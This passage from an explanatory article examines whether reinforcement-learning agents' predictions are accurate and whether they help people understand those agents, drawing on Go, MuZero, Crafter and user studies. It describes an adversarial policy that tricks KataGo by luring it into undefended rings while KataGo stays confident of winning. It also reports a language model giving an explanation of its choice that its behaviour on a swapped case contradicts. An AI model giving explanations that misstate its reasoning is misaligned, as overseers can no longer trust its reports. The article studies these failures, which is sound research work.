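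Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a prediction *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment. They studied a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital had previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment never does harm and the hospital gives it to those with the better outlook, the prediction is always self-fulfilling, whatever its initial accuracy. A rise in AUC then means that some patients have gained a helpful treatment if the hospital used to treat no one, but that some have lost one if it used to treat everyone. In simulations, harmful policies of this kind appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

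They also proved that a prediction which is well calibrated both before and after people start using it has been useless for their decisions. Suppose a calibrated model gives a group a risk of 20%, so 20% of the group have the outcome. If the model still gives 20% after people start using it, and is still calibrated, then 20% still have the outcome, so anything people did differently did not change that group's rate.

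A useful warning therefore tends to look like an error. Suppose the supervisor in the shop arranges an emergency delivery whenever predicted stock-outs are above 0.5. Stock-outs become rare on those days, so the predictions look far too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue against the common advice to update a model when its accuracy drops, because they think accuracy is the wrong thing to monitor. In the shop, retraining could leave the shelf empty. Low stock would look safe in the new records because the supervisor always stepped in, so the retrained predictions would be low and the supervisor would stop arranging emergency deliveries. The asthma example follows the same pattern, with intensive care in place of the deliveries.

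### A prediction for every action, including doing nothing

The supervisor needed a prediction for cancelling the order as well as one for placing it. Suppose that after an order of 40, the chance of a stock-out is 0.02 tonight and on every later day. Without the order, the chance is 0.5 tonight, and the agent makes up the shortfall tomorrow.

| Tonight | From tomorrow | Predicted stock-outs |
|---|---|---|
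| Order 40 | Main policy | 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20 |
| Order nothing | Main policy | 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68 |
| Order nothing | Order nothing | 0.50 + 9 = 9.50 |

The first two rows would show the supervisor that cancelling the order more than triples the predicted stock-outs. The grocery agent of Kalwar and colleagues could produce such rows for its own target policies without further training, because zero is one of its 14 order sizes.

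The last row shows a mistake a supervisor can still make. A prediction for "order nothing" normally assumes that the agent returns to its main policy tomorrow. A supervisor who accepts 0.68 tonight, and accepts similar figures on later nights for the same reason, ends up never ordering, a policy with a predicted value of 9.5. Someone who plans to regularly overrule the agent needs predictions whose target policy includes the overruling.

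The other drawback is that an agent gets most of its experience from the actions it prefers, so its predictions for the others can be much worse, as the taxi simulation of Ruggeri and colleagues showed. If an agent explores with one order in ten, the rate Kalwar and colleagues used when they retrained their agents for new rewards, and does so at random, it tries any particular rejected order about once in 140 decisions. Their exploring agent makes only a quarter of its exploratory orders at random, so it tries an order that none of its predictions favours only about once in 560 decisions. It tries the order with the lowest predicted waste at least once in 40. That will often be an order of zero, so this agent may have learned more about ordering nothing than about most of the other orders it rejects.

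In a simulator, an engineer can make the agent try every action more often. A shop would have to leave real shelves empty to learn what happens when nobody orders. Caruana and colleagues consider it usually unethical for hospitals to vary patients' care just to collect better data. The pneumonia records can't have contained many asthmatics whom doctors had sent home, so a model would have had to guess their risk from other patients.

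## When is the prediction wrong, and how can that be noticed?

A prediction head outputs a number in every state, including states unlike any in its training. If the shop's agent never encountered a power cut in training, it will still predict the stock-outs that follow one, and a reader can't tell from the number alone that it is a guess.

### Where the errors come from

The network extrapolates when it makes predictions about rare states, such as a power cut, or rare actions, such as orders that the agent normally rejects. It extrapolates from whatever cases it learned to represent as similar during training.

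Predictions about a policy other than the agent's own are even harder to learn. An agent that chooses the same action as the target policy a quarter of the time will do so five times in a row only about once in 1,024 attempts, so it hardly ever sees where that policy leads. Such learning can also diverge with a neural network, which Kalwar's group suspected had happened in its grid world.

Temporal-difference learning also builds estimates on other estimates. The gap between the correct prediction *v<sup>τ</sup>* and the agent's estimate *v* is the expected discounted sum of all the temporal-difference errors δ that would follow under the target policy:

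$$v^{\tau}(s) - v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \delta_{t+k} \;\middle|\; S_t = s\right]$$

(Each later estimate appears in the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so these estimates cancel, leaving only the cumulants and *v(s)*.) If the errors average 0.02 per step and all have the same sign, the prediction is off by 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and by 2 when γ = 0.99, even though an average error of 0.02 would look excellent on a training chart.

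Finally, predictions can become wrong when the world changes after training. If the supplier starts delivering milk a day late, a predictor that is no longer updated will still make predictions as if the milk arrived immediately.

### How a useless prediction can have a low error

Measuring the error may not reveal these faults. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, show that it can favour the wrong predictor. They compare two predictors of a signal that switches between 0 and 1. One rises and falls before the signal does. The other repeats the signal's last value, so it reacts only after each change, yet its total error is lower. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) had already used such a pair to argue that an accurate prediction is not necessarily useful.

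Suppose the shop's milk shelf alternates between ten days full and ten days empty, and the agent predicts only whether it will be empty tomorrow. A predictor that repeats today's state is wrong on two days in every twenty, so its average error is 0.1. A second predictor outputs 0.65 before each empty day and 0.35 before each full one, so its average error is 0.35. The first predictor also has the lower error if the errors are squared before averaging (0.10 against 0.12). But only the second gives the manager any warning before the milk runs out.

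Kearney and colleagues found the same problem in a small walled pen in the game Minecraft. Two predictors learned whether the agent would touch something if it reached out. One used 100 pixels of the agent's view, and the other had a single constant input, so all it could do was raise its estimate while the agent was touching a wall and lower it afterwards. The predictor with the constant input scored better on the error measure, even though it received no visual information.

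The measure they used, RUPEE, estimates how far a predictor is from the best it can do *with its inputs*. A predictor with one constant input soon gets close to its best, even though that best is poor. Researchers use RUPEE because they can compute it while an agent learns about a policy it isn't following, when there are no complete outcomes to compare predictions with.

The error also affected other predictions. Kearney and colleagues used each touch prediction as the cumulant for two more, which predicted whether the agent would touch something after turning left or after turning right. Those built on the blind predictor were badly wrong. One still predicted a wall on the left while the agent was turning away from it. Their RUPEE was only slightly higher than that of the good ones, and the researchers could see the fault clearly only because the room was simple enough to work out what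 the predictions should have been.

One proposal is to look at how the predictor learns. The learning algorithm gives each weight its own step size, which shrinks as the weight settles. Dividing the size of a weight by its step size gives a score that is high when the input matters and its weight has settled. In one small world, this score separated the blind predictor from the other one. The score tests whether the inputs are relevant, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is right in any particular state.

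A measured error also reflects only the states that were tested. A robot's record contains a small part of what could happen to it, and Kearney and colleagues point out that testing on this part gives no weight to errors everywhere else.

### Confident until the capture

The clearest case of a policy and a prediction failing together is in the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture any stones they surround completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its shared layers feed several output heads. One suggests moves, another predicts the chance of winning, and auxiliary heads predict, among other things, who will own each point at the end of the game. KataGo uses the first two heads to search ahead and doesn't use the auxiliary predictions to play.

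Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a Go program solely to beat KataGo. The program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was playing at a setting far stronger than the best human players, although amateurs easily beat the program.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win. The prediction often fell sharply only one move before the capture. In some games it swung back and forth first. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes one game in which the predicted chance of winning was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250, over 99% at move 254, under 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and under 1% at move 272. The opponent captured the ring on the next move.

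Comparing KataGo's moves with its predictions during these games would usually have shown a good fit, because both came from the same mistake. KataGo left the ring undefended and predicted a win. Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones to break the ring while keeping the best move and the player in the lead the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, and the difference showed up strongly in a few parts of layer 26, one of the shared layers.

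The win prediction is KataGo's main value estimate. Wang and colleagues don't report what the territory heads predicted during the attack, but those heads take their input from the same layers as the win prediction, so their predictions about the rings were probably wrong too.

Large rings are rare in ordinary play, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them. Its developer then started about 0.08% of the training games from ring positions, and the original opponent soon stopped winning. But after more training, the opponent learned a variation that won 47% of games against the repaired program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used a larger ring to beat a version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Training on some rare states evidently didn't teach KataGo about others that a person would find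 nearly identical.

An ordering agent could fail in the same way. If its shared layers treat frozen milk as fresh, it will order nothing and predict no stock-outs. The manager is reassured because the two outputs agree, even though both rest on the same mistake.

### Asking MuZero about moves it would not make

MuZero, the planning agent from the Sokoban tests, searches with a learned model that predicts the rewards of the moves it simulates. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested these predictions on moves the agent would hardly ever choose. The researchers trained 80 agents on Cart Pole, Atari Breakout and a version of Lunar Lander with no randomness. From states the agents visited, they tried every sequence of a few actions, such as all 256 sequences of eight pushes in Cart Pole, and compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the game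 gave.

The model's error was larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to take. This held in all three games, and the effect seemed to grow with more training, perhaps because the agents' behavior became less varied and they saw even less of the alternatives. Errors also grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

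MuZero plays well despite this because its search favours moves to which its policy assigns a high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves. When He and colleagues removed this preference from a version of the search that relied only on the learned model, that version failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

An explanation doesn't have this protection, because a manager who asks why the agent didn't order 10 units is asking about an action it seldom takes. MuZero's model predicts rewards rather than stock-outs, and the three games involve no chance, so the size of its errors won't carry over to a shop.

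### Simulating every action

The comparison by He and colleagues is also the most informative check for anyone with a simulator. Lin and colleagues checked their embedded self-prediction agents similarly, by averaging many simulated runs for every possible first action. This check covers actions the agent rejected, which its own records mostly don't cover.

Checking a prediction takes many runs when outcomes are random. If the chance of a stock-out is about one half, the average over 200 runs has a standard error of 0.035, and the difference between the averages for two orders has a standard error of 0.05. A predicted advantage of 0.05 would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise. An event with a 1% chance would occur only about twice in 200 runs.

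The tester must also choose the starting states, because simulations of ordinary Go games would have contained very few rings. Any mistake in the simulator also affects the check. If the simulated supplier delivers immediately and the real one takes a day, a wrong prediction can match the simulation perfectly.

In a few settings, predictions can be checked against exact answers. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with a program that solves certain Go endgames perfectly. Starting from winning positions in one set of puzzles, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games against this solver. In one position that it got wrong, its predicted chance of winning stayed below 0.4 for every move shown, although one of the moves wins. In another, losing moves kept high predictions, so KataGo couldn't distinguish them from the winning ones, and a contrast between two moves would have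 been worthless. More computation with the same network didn't fix this, since KataGo found a winning move after a short search and then switched to a losing one when it searched for longer.

### Calibration on held-out data

A manager without a simulator can check the predictions against the shop's records. The manager sets aside some weeks that the predictor did not train on, groups the days by predicted stock-outs, and compares the average prediction in each group with the average outcome. If the prediction is a discounted sum, the outcome is calculated the same way. This comparison shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall, and it can reveal a change in conditions if the records are recent. An even easier check is to look for impossible values, such as the negative stock-outs in the grocery maps.

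A calibrated prediction may still be useless. If one product in five runs out each day, a predictor that outputs 0.2 for every product and every order is perfectly calibrated, but all its contrasts are zero. A calibration check also covers only the orders that the agent placed, in the situations that came up. KataGo's predictions of the winner had a low error in games against itself, but the error was higher for most of the game in games that it lost to the trained opponent. Testing on more held-out games against itself would not have revealed this.

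### Variance and surprise

An agent can also monitor its own predictions. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* recommends that the agent estimate the variance of each one so it can rely less on uncertain ones. The article adds that high variance doesn't distinguish a prediction the agent has just begun to learn from one that is still poor after long training, so it suggests also tracking how much the agent is still learning.

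High variance can come from randomness in the outcome rather than from the agent's ignorance. If a coin toss decides whether the delivery comes, the variance is as high as it can be, although a prediction of 0.5 is exactly right. A wrong prediction with a low variance estimate is more dangerous. The agent learns both from the same experience, so whatever makes the prediction wrong in an unfamiliar state may also make the variance estimate too low.

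*Unexpected demon error* measures surprise, where a "demon" is one of the predictors in Horde. It averages the demon's recent temporal-difference errors and divides the result by their usual spread. Random errors are both positive and negative, so they average out. Suppose the errors usually scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and then average 0.3 after the supplier starts delivering late. The surprise rises from about 0 to 1.5. Researchers have used the measure to detect changes in a robot's surroundings or body, and the article reports that learned step sizes can also reveal a broken sensor.

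Both signals need something surprising to happen first, so neither can test a prediction for an order that the agent never places. They can also miss an error that is consistent over time. While KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays at 0.99 from one move to the next, the temporal-difference error is

$$0 + 0.99 - 0.99 = 0,$$

since a game of Go has no result until it ends and the prediction has no discount. Each wrong estimate confirms the one before. A surprise measure would have stayed near zero until the prediction collapsed, often one move before the capture.

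### A second predictor

A predictor with its own layers can reveal faults in the layers that the policy and its heads share. If its prediction about the frozen milk differs from that of the agent's head, the manager knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. A separate predictor can't reveal faults that come from shared data.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses this kind of check on KataGo's territory predictions, to make sure they reflect the board and not a quirk of the prediction head. The paper compares them with the average result of 200 games that another program, Leela Zero, plays out from the position. This is a much better check than running KataGo a second time. But Leela Zero also learned by playing against itself, and a human expert from Wang and colleagues' team beat it with the same ring trick, so in a ring position KataGo's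 prediction could match Leela Zero's results and still be wrong.

A different kind of network didn't help either. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, and some people suspected that this made it miscount large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly, but it still lost 78% of its games to an adapted version of the opponent. They now consider training by self-play a likely cause. For the shop, a second predictor trained on the same sales records is therefore a weaker check than one trained on another shop's records, or on records from a period when people placed the orders.

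### Changing the state and checking the order of the answers

Someone who doesn't know the correct value of a prediction may still know which of two values should be higher. For example, more milk on the shelf should not raise the predicted stock-outs. In October 2026, Naderi and colleagues built a systematic test from this idea for their agent, which plays the survival game Crafter. They changed one thing in a state, used the game's rules to decide which version should have the highest value, and counted how often the agent gave that version the highest value. They tested the agent's main value function, which estimates future reward, rather than an auxiliary prediction, but the method would work for either.

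| What the value should reflect | States tested | Correct order | If the order were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron is worth most with a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Nearby water is worth most to a thirsty agent in poor health | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
| A nearby cow is worth most to a hungry agent in poor health | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |

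The last column is a simple calculation that treats all orders as equally likely. The test needs no simulator and can find a prediction that moves in the wrong direction, but not one that moves in the right direction by the wrong amount. It also depends on the tester's idea of the right order. Naderi and colleagues note that the agent often gives a state with stone a lower value if the state also includes the wood pickaxe needed to mine it. A fuller inventory lowers the agent's estimates, and stone is so common that seeing some adds little. An altered state may also never occur in play, in which case the estimate means little.

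The study also links the estimates to a strange habit. In 69% of 10,000 games, the agent ended its life by walking into lava. Crafter gives 1 point for each new achievement and takes away 0.1 for each lost point of health, which the agent earns back if it recovers. Lava ends the game at once with no penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing a point of health now and regaining it ten steps later is worth

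$$-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx -0.01.$$

Once the agent has collected nearly everything, staying alive can therefore have negative value. Just before the agent entered the lava, the estimated value was negative in 72% of cases, and food, water or energy was low in 99%, so the agent would soon lose health. When Naderi and colleagues trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, it did not walk into lava and did much better at the two hardest tasks, collecting diamonds and eating plants.

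The explanation fits the reward rules well and led to a repair that worked, but this doesn't prove that negative estimates made the agent step into the lava. The value network doesn't choose the moves, and its estimates are close to zero late in the game, so it would help to know how often they are negative at other late moments. The penalty would also have taught the agent to avoid stepping into lava by accident. A more direct test would only make staying alive more attractive, for instance by no longer deducting points for lost health, without penalizing death by lava.

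## Do people understand agents better when they see the predictions?

Few researchers have checked whether explanations help people understand a reinforcement-learning agent. Only 16 of the 74 papers in a survey of explainable reinforcement learning included a user study, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

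### Bars of predicted reward

In a laboratory study, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) had 124 people watch an agent play a simple war game. None of the participants studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. The agent controlled a tank and attacked one of the objects around it at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage.

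One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. Another saw the agent's reward decomposition as one bar for each of six types of predicted reward, such as damage to enemy forts. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only the game. At each decision point, people predicted the agent's attack before they saw it and any explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions for four basic ideas, such as that the agent attacks enemies rather than friends.

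Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, on a scale where 100 means all four ideas. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit from the bars alone. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who did not, and those who saw bars scored higher (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was less clear (p = 0.086).

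Some of the benefit may be shallow. One of the four ideas was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who wrote this had seen the bars. The tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which nearly gives the answer away.

The bars also had a fault. They showed large losses from damage to friends even when the agent was about to attack an enemy, although the trained agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no alternative. Anderson and colleagues traced this to training, when the agent learned its predictions while exploring and sometimes attacked its own side at random. Only eight people remarked on the large losses, all of whom had seen the bars. One of them sensibly guessed that the agent was afraid of meeting a map with only friendly forts, but nobody could have worked out the actual cause from the bars.

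People who saw the bars also reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007).

The results were mixed when people had to predict the agent's next attack. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. At one of these, a participant with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's health, which objects were friendly and which enemies were healthiest, and chose the wrong target. Someone in the control group chose the right one by assuming the agent would attack the weakest enemy. At another decision point, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong.

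The bars did seem to help people understand one odd habit of the agent, which ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. At all three decision points with an enemy tank, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without. Only 19 people predicted correctly at the hardest of the three, and about two-thirds of them had seen the bars. But the researchers picked out these situations after looking at the results, so the findings are more useful as ideas for new experiments than as evidence. No group clearly improved at predicting over the 14 decisions.

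### Working out an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues instead asked people to identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it survived, so its goal was to lose a life quickly. They then showed 100 people, recruited online, a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

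All participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, then rated how well each kind helped them understand the goal and how easy it made the task.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Understanding (1 to 5) | Ease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |
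| Summary of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |

The reward summaries come from temporal reward decomposition and are the closest of the four to an auxiliary prediction. Their 34.9% average overstates how well they worked, because one goal raised it. People were right 50.5% of the time about the agent whose goal was to lose a life, probably because only that agent had negative rewards and they just had to notice the minus signs. The average for the other three goals works out at about 30%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

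The summaries contained more information than people got out of them. For example, the agent that tried to survive earned half a point at every step, while the one that hunted ghosts earned a whole point now and then. To use this difference, people had to know how each goal was rewarded and recognise the pattern in a graph.

The videos did much better, but they show what an agent did in the past, not what it predicts. Towers and colleagues had no comparison group that watched ordinary clips of the agent playing, so it isn't clear how much choosing a similar situation helped. Accuracy also varied by goal, from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts. Knowing the agent's goal is only part of what a manager wants, because someone who knows that an agent is trying to survive still may not know why it turned left.

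### Feeling sure and being right

Towers and colleagues would have ranked the explanations wrongly if they had relied on ratings. People thought the sentences about the next action helped them understand almost as much as the videos did, but they were right only about half as often with the sentences. They rated the reward summaries lowest, although their answers with these were the second most accurate. Overall, the ratings for understanding and ease did not correlate with how many goals people identified.

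People also rated their confidence in each answer. With the videos, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the sentences about the next action, accuracy fell from 29% to 21%. With the reward summaries, people were confident or very confident in 180 of their 400 answers, and 63% of those were wrong.

Some participants said that the survey or the explanations had confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Careless answers would weaken any link between confidence and accuracy. But the same people's confidence was a reasonable guide to their accuracy with the videos, so carelessness can't be the only cause.

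According to Towers and colleagues, two earlier studies also found that people performed poorly while feeling confident. One was the study that paired policy summaries with reward decomposition. High satisfaction ratings may show that people are willing to use a display, but they are not evidence that people learned anything true about the agent.

### When a person and a machine share a task

*Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* argues that people work better with a machine when they can perceive its predictions, and cites experiments in which a person and a machine share a task. The papers reporting those experiments are much more tentative, and most of them tested a single person.

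In *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch*, Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski (2016) studied a robotic arm of the kind used to develop prostheses. Its user can move only one joint at a time, and switching between joints is slow, so the arm learned to switch by itself. Its general value function has a cumulant of 1 if the user goes on to move the new joint and 0 if the user switches back, with no discounting until then. The prediction therefore estimates the probability that the user will accept a switch. The arm switches when this estimate exceeds 0.3, provided that the arm is still and the user hasn't begun to switch.

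One able-bodied person tested the arm with and without a vibration on the forearm that sped up as the prediction rose. In the trial the paper shows in detail, the arm switched by itself 12 times in three minutes with the vibration and only once without it. Without the vibration, the user often made mistakes because he didn't know whether the arm was about to switch. With it, he needed fewer manual switches, but the total switching time was about the same as with an arm that only reordered the list of joints. He also said he needed the vibration less once the arm had learned to switch consistently.

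*Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* cites Edwards and colleagues for the claim that participants consistently expressed a lack of trust when they couldn't see the predictions. Edwards and colleagues describe one user's uncertainty and mistakes, but they did not measure trust.

*Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb* (Parker, Edwards and Pilarski, 2019) reports the largest of these experiments, which had five participants. They wore blindfolds and listened to music while moving a robotic arm back and forth in a box, trying to get close to the walls without hitting them hard. In one condition, a vibration started when the load on the motor showed that the arm was already touching a wall. In another, it started when the predicted load over roughly the next 0.6 seconds was high. The average load was significantly lower with the predictive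 vibration than with the reactive one (p = 0.038) or with none (p = 0.031). But everyone did the predictive condition last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The arm had learned its prediction while people deliberately pushed it against the walls. The vibration therefore warned people what would happen if they kept acting as they had in training, and it was useful because they then acted differently. Parker and colleagues stopped the learning before the test. They note that a predictor that kept learning in this way would "forget" the walls once people avoided them. Similarly, retrained stock-out predictions would stop warning the supervisor who always arranges emergency deliveries.

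Sound cues were less successful in a virtual foraging game. *Learned human-agent decision-making, communication and joint action in a virtual reality environment* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2019) tested one person, who was also a co-author. He collected fruit that gained and lost value as its colour changed, but he couldn't see the colours at night. An assistant learned from him what each colour was worth and played sounds for fruit it predicted to be valuable. One version always played the sounds, and another learned when to play them.

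With the sounds, he collected more fruit at night but also made more mistakes. The scores suggested a possible benefit from the assistant that learned when to play a sound only when the researchers left out every event that lost points. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* nevertheless cites the study as showing that people foraged better with the cues.

Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, ran a longer test, again with a single member of the research team. Over 90 five-minute trials in virtual reality, he stood in a warm spot to collect heat and had to step away before a cold wind struck, about every 20 seconds. In most trials, one of two assistants predicted the wind and made a hand-held controller vibrate. When the wind came at regular intervals, it hit him less often with either assistant than with none. At random intervals, only the faster-learning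 assistant reduced how often it hit him. Neither assistant significantly increased his points in any condition, and at random intervals he spent less time in the warm spot with the faster-learning one.

He nearly always waited for the faster assistant's signal but often moved before the slower one's. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, a separate account of the same experiment, suggests that early experience may have shaped his trust in each assistant, but draws no firm conclusion. The difference may have a simpler explanation, because the slower assistant tended to signal later. Someone who ignored both assistants and counted the seconds would also have moved before its signal more often.

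Extra predictions can hurt performance even when they are perfectly accurate. Pilarski and colleagues also tested a learning program in a simplified version of the task. In one setting, where the best strategy was to stay in the warm spot, the program scored lower with exact warnings about the wind than with none. They think it first had to learn to ignore the warnings.

### Knowing the future and knowing the agent

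Most of these experiments test whether a prediction helps a person act, not whether it explains an agent. Parker and colleagues' participants chose every movement of the arm, so there was no agent's choice to explain. In the foraging game and Frost Hollow, the assistants only gave signals, and the person needed to know about the fruit or the wind rather than the assistant.

The vibration in Edwards and colleagues' experiment helped the user decide whether to wait, and it faithfully showed why the arm was about to switch, because the arm acted on the same number. This is the best example of a person working more smoothly with a machine because its reasons were visible, but it comes from one person and a very simple rule. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of knowing why the arm would switch from that of knowing when, since a light that came on a second before each switch might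 have worked as well.

In the shop, a separate network could predict that the milk will run out on Thursday, and the manager could arrange a delivery. The prediction would be just as useful if the ordering agent had never used anything like it. To show that a display explains the agent, researchers should compare it with equally accurate predictions from a program unconnected to the agent. If people do just as well with those, the display helped them understand the shop rather than the agent.

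### Can an observer predict what the agent will do?

An explanation that reveals how an agent decides should help people predict its decisions in other situations. To test this, researchers can show an observer one decision, change the situation slightly, and ask what the agent will do now. They then compare the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation, so they don't need to ask how satisfied anyone is.

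In February 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to language models' explanations of their own answers. Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, divides the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement that was possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the proportion of the model's answers that the observer predicts correctly. If an observer is right 60% of the time without the explanation and 70% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. A negative value means the explanation made the observer's predictions less accurate.

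In a typical question, a model read a description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. The observer then predicted the model's answer for another patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. Both patients came from the same real records, which avoided combinations of traits that would rarely or never occur. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, and it used five other language models as observers instead of people.

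Explanations from all 18 models raised prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. But an explanation can improve predictions just by being plausible, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. For the other four families, the difference between the two gains was 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points.

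Explanations from a model that had no information about how the original one reached its answer therefore produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Mayne and colleagues conclude from the remaining tenth that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This seems reasonable, but the difference between a model's own explanations and the substitutes is much better evidence for it than the total gain.

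Some explanations can also mislead observers even when explanations help on average. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

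None of the user studies above ran this test on auxiliary predictions. Anderson and colleagues came closest. Their participants saw bars for the agent's earlier attacks and then predicted its next one. But each new decision point was a new map, so many things changed at once. People may have failed because the map was hard to judge rather than because the bars were uninformative.

In the shop example, researchers could show people that the agent ordered 30 units, along with the stock-outs and waste it predicted for orders of 30 and 10. They would then change the shelf life or the demand forecast and ask people what the agent would order. For comparison, one group would see no predictions, and another would see predictions from a separate network trained on the same sales. If the agent's own predictions helped people more than the separate network's did, the agent's predictions would contain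 information specific to the agent.

Even this would not prove that the agent uses its predictions, because in Sokoban, simulated runs also helped to predict the behavior of agents that did not use them. The observers in the shop test should be people, because a language model might well work out the goal from a graph of expected rewards, but most of the people who saw such graphs in Towers and colleagues' survey did not.
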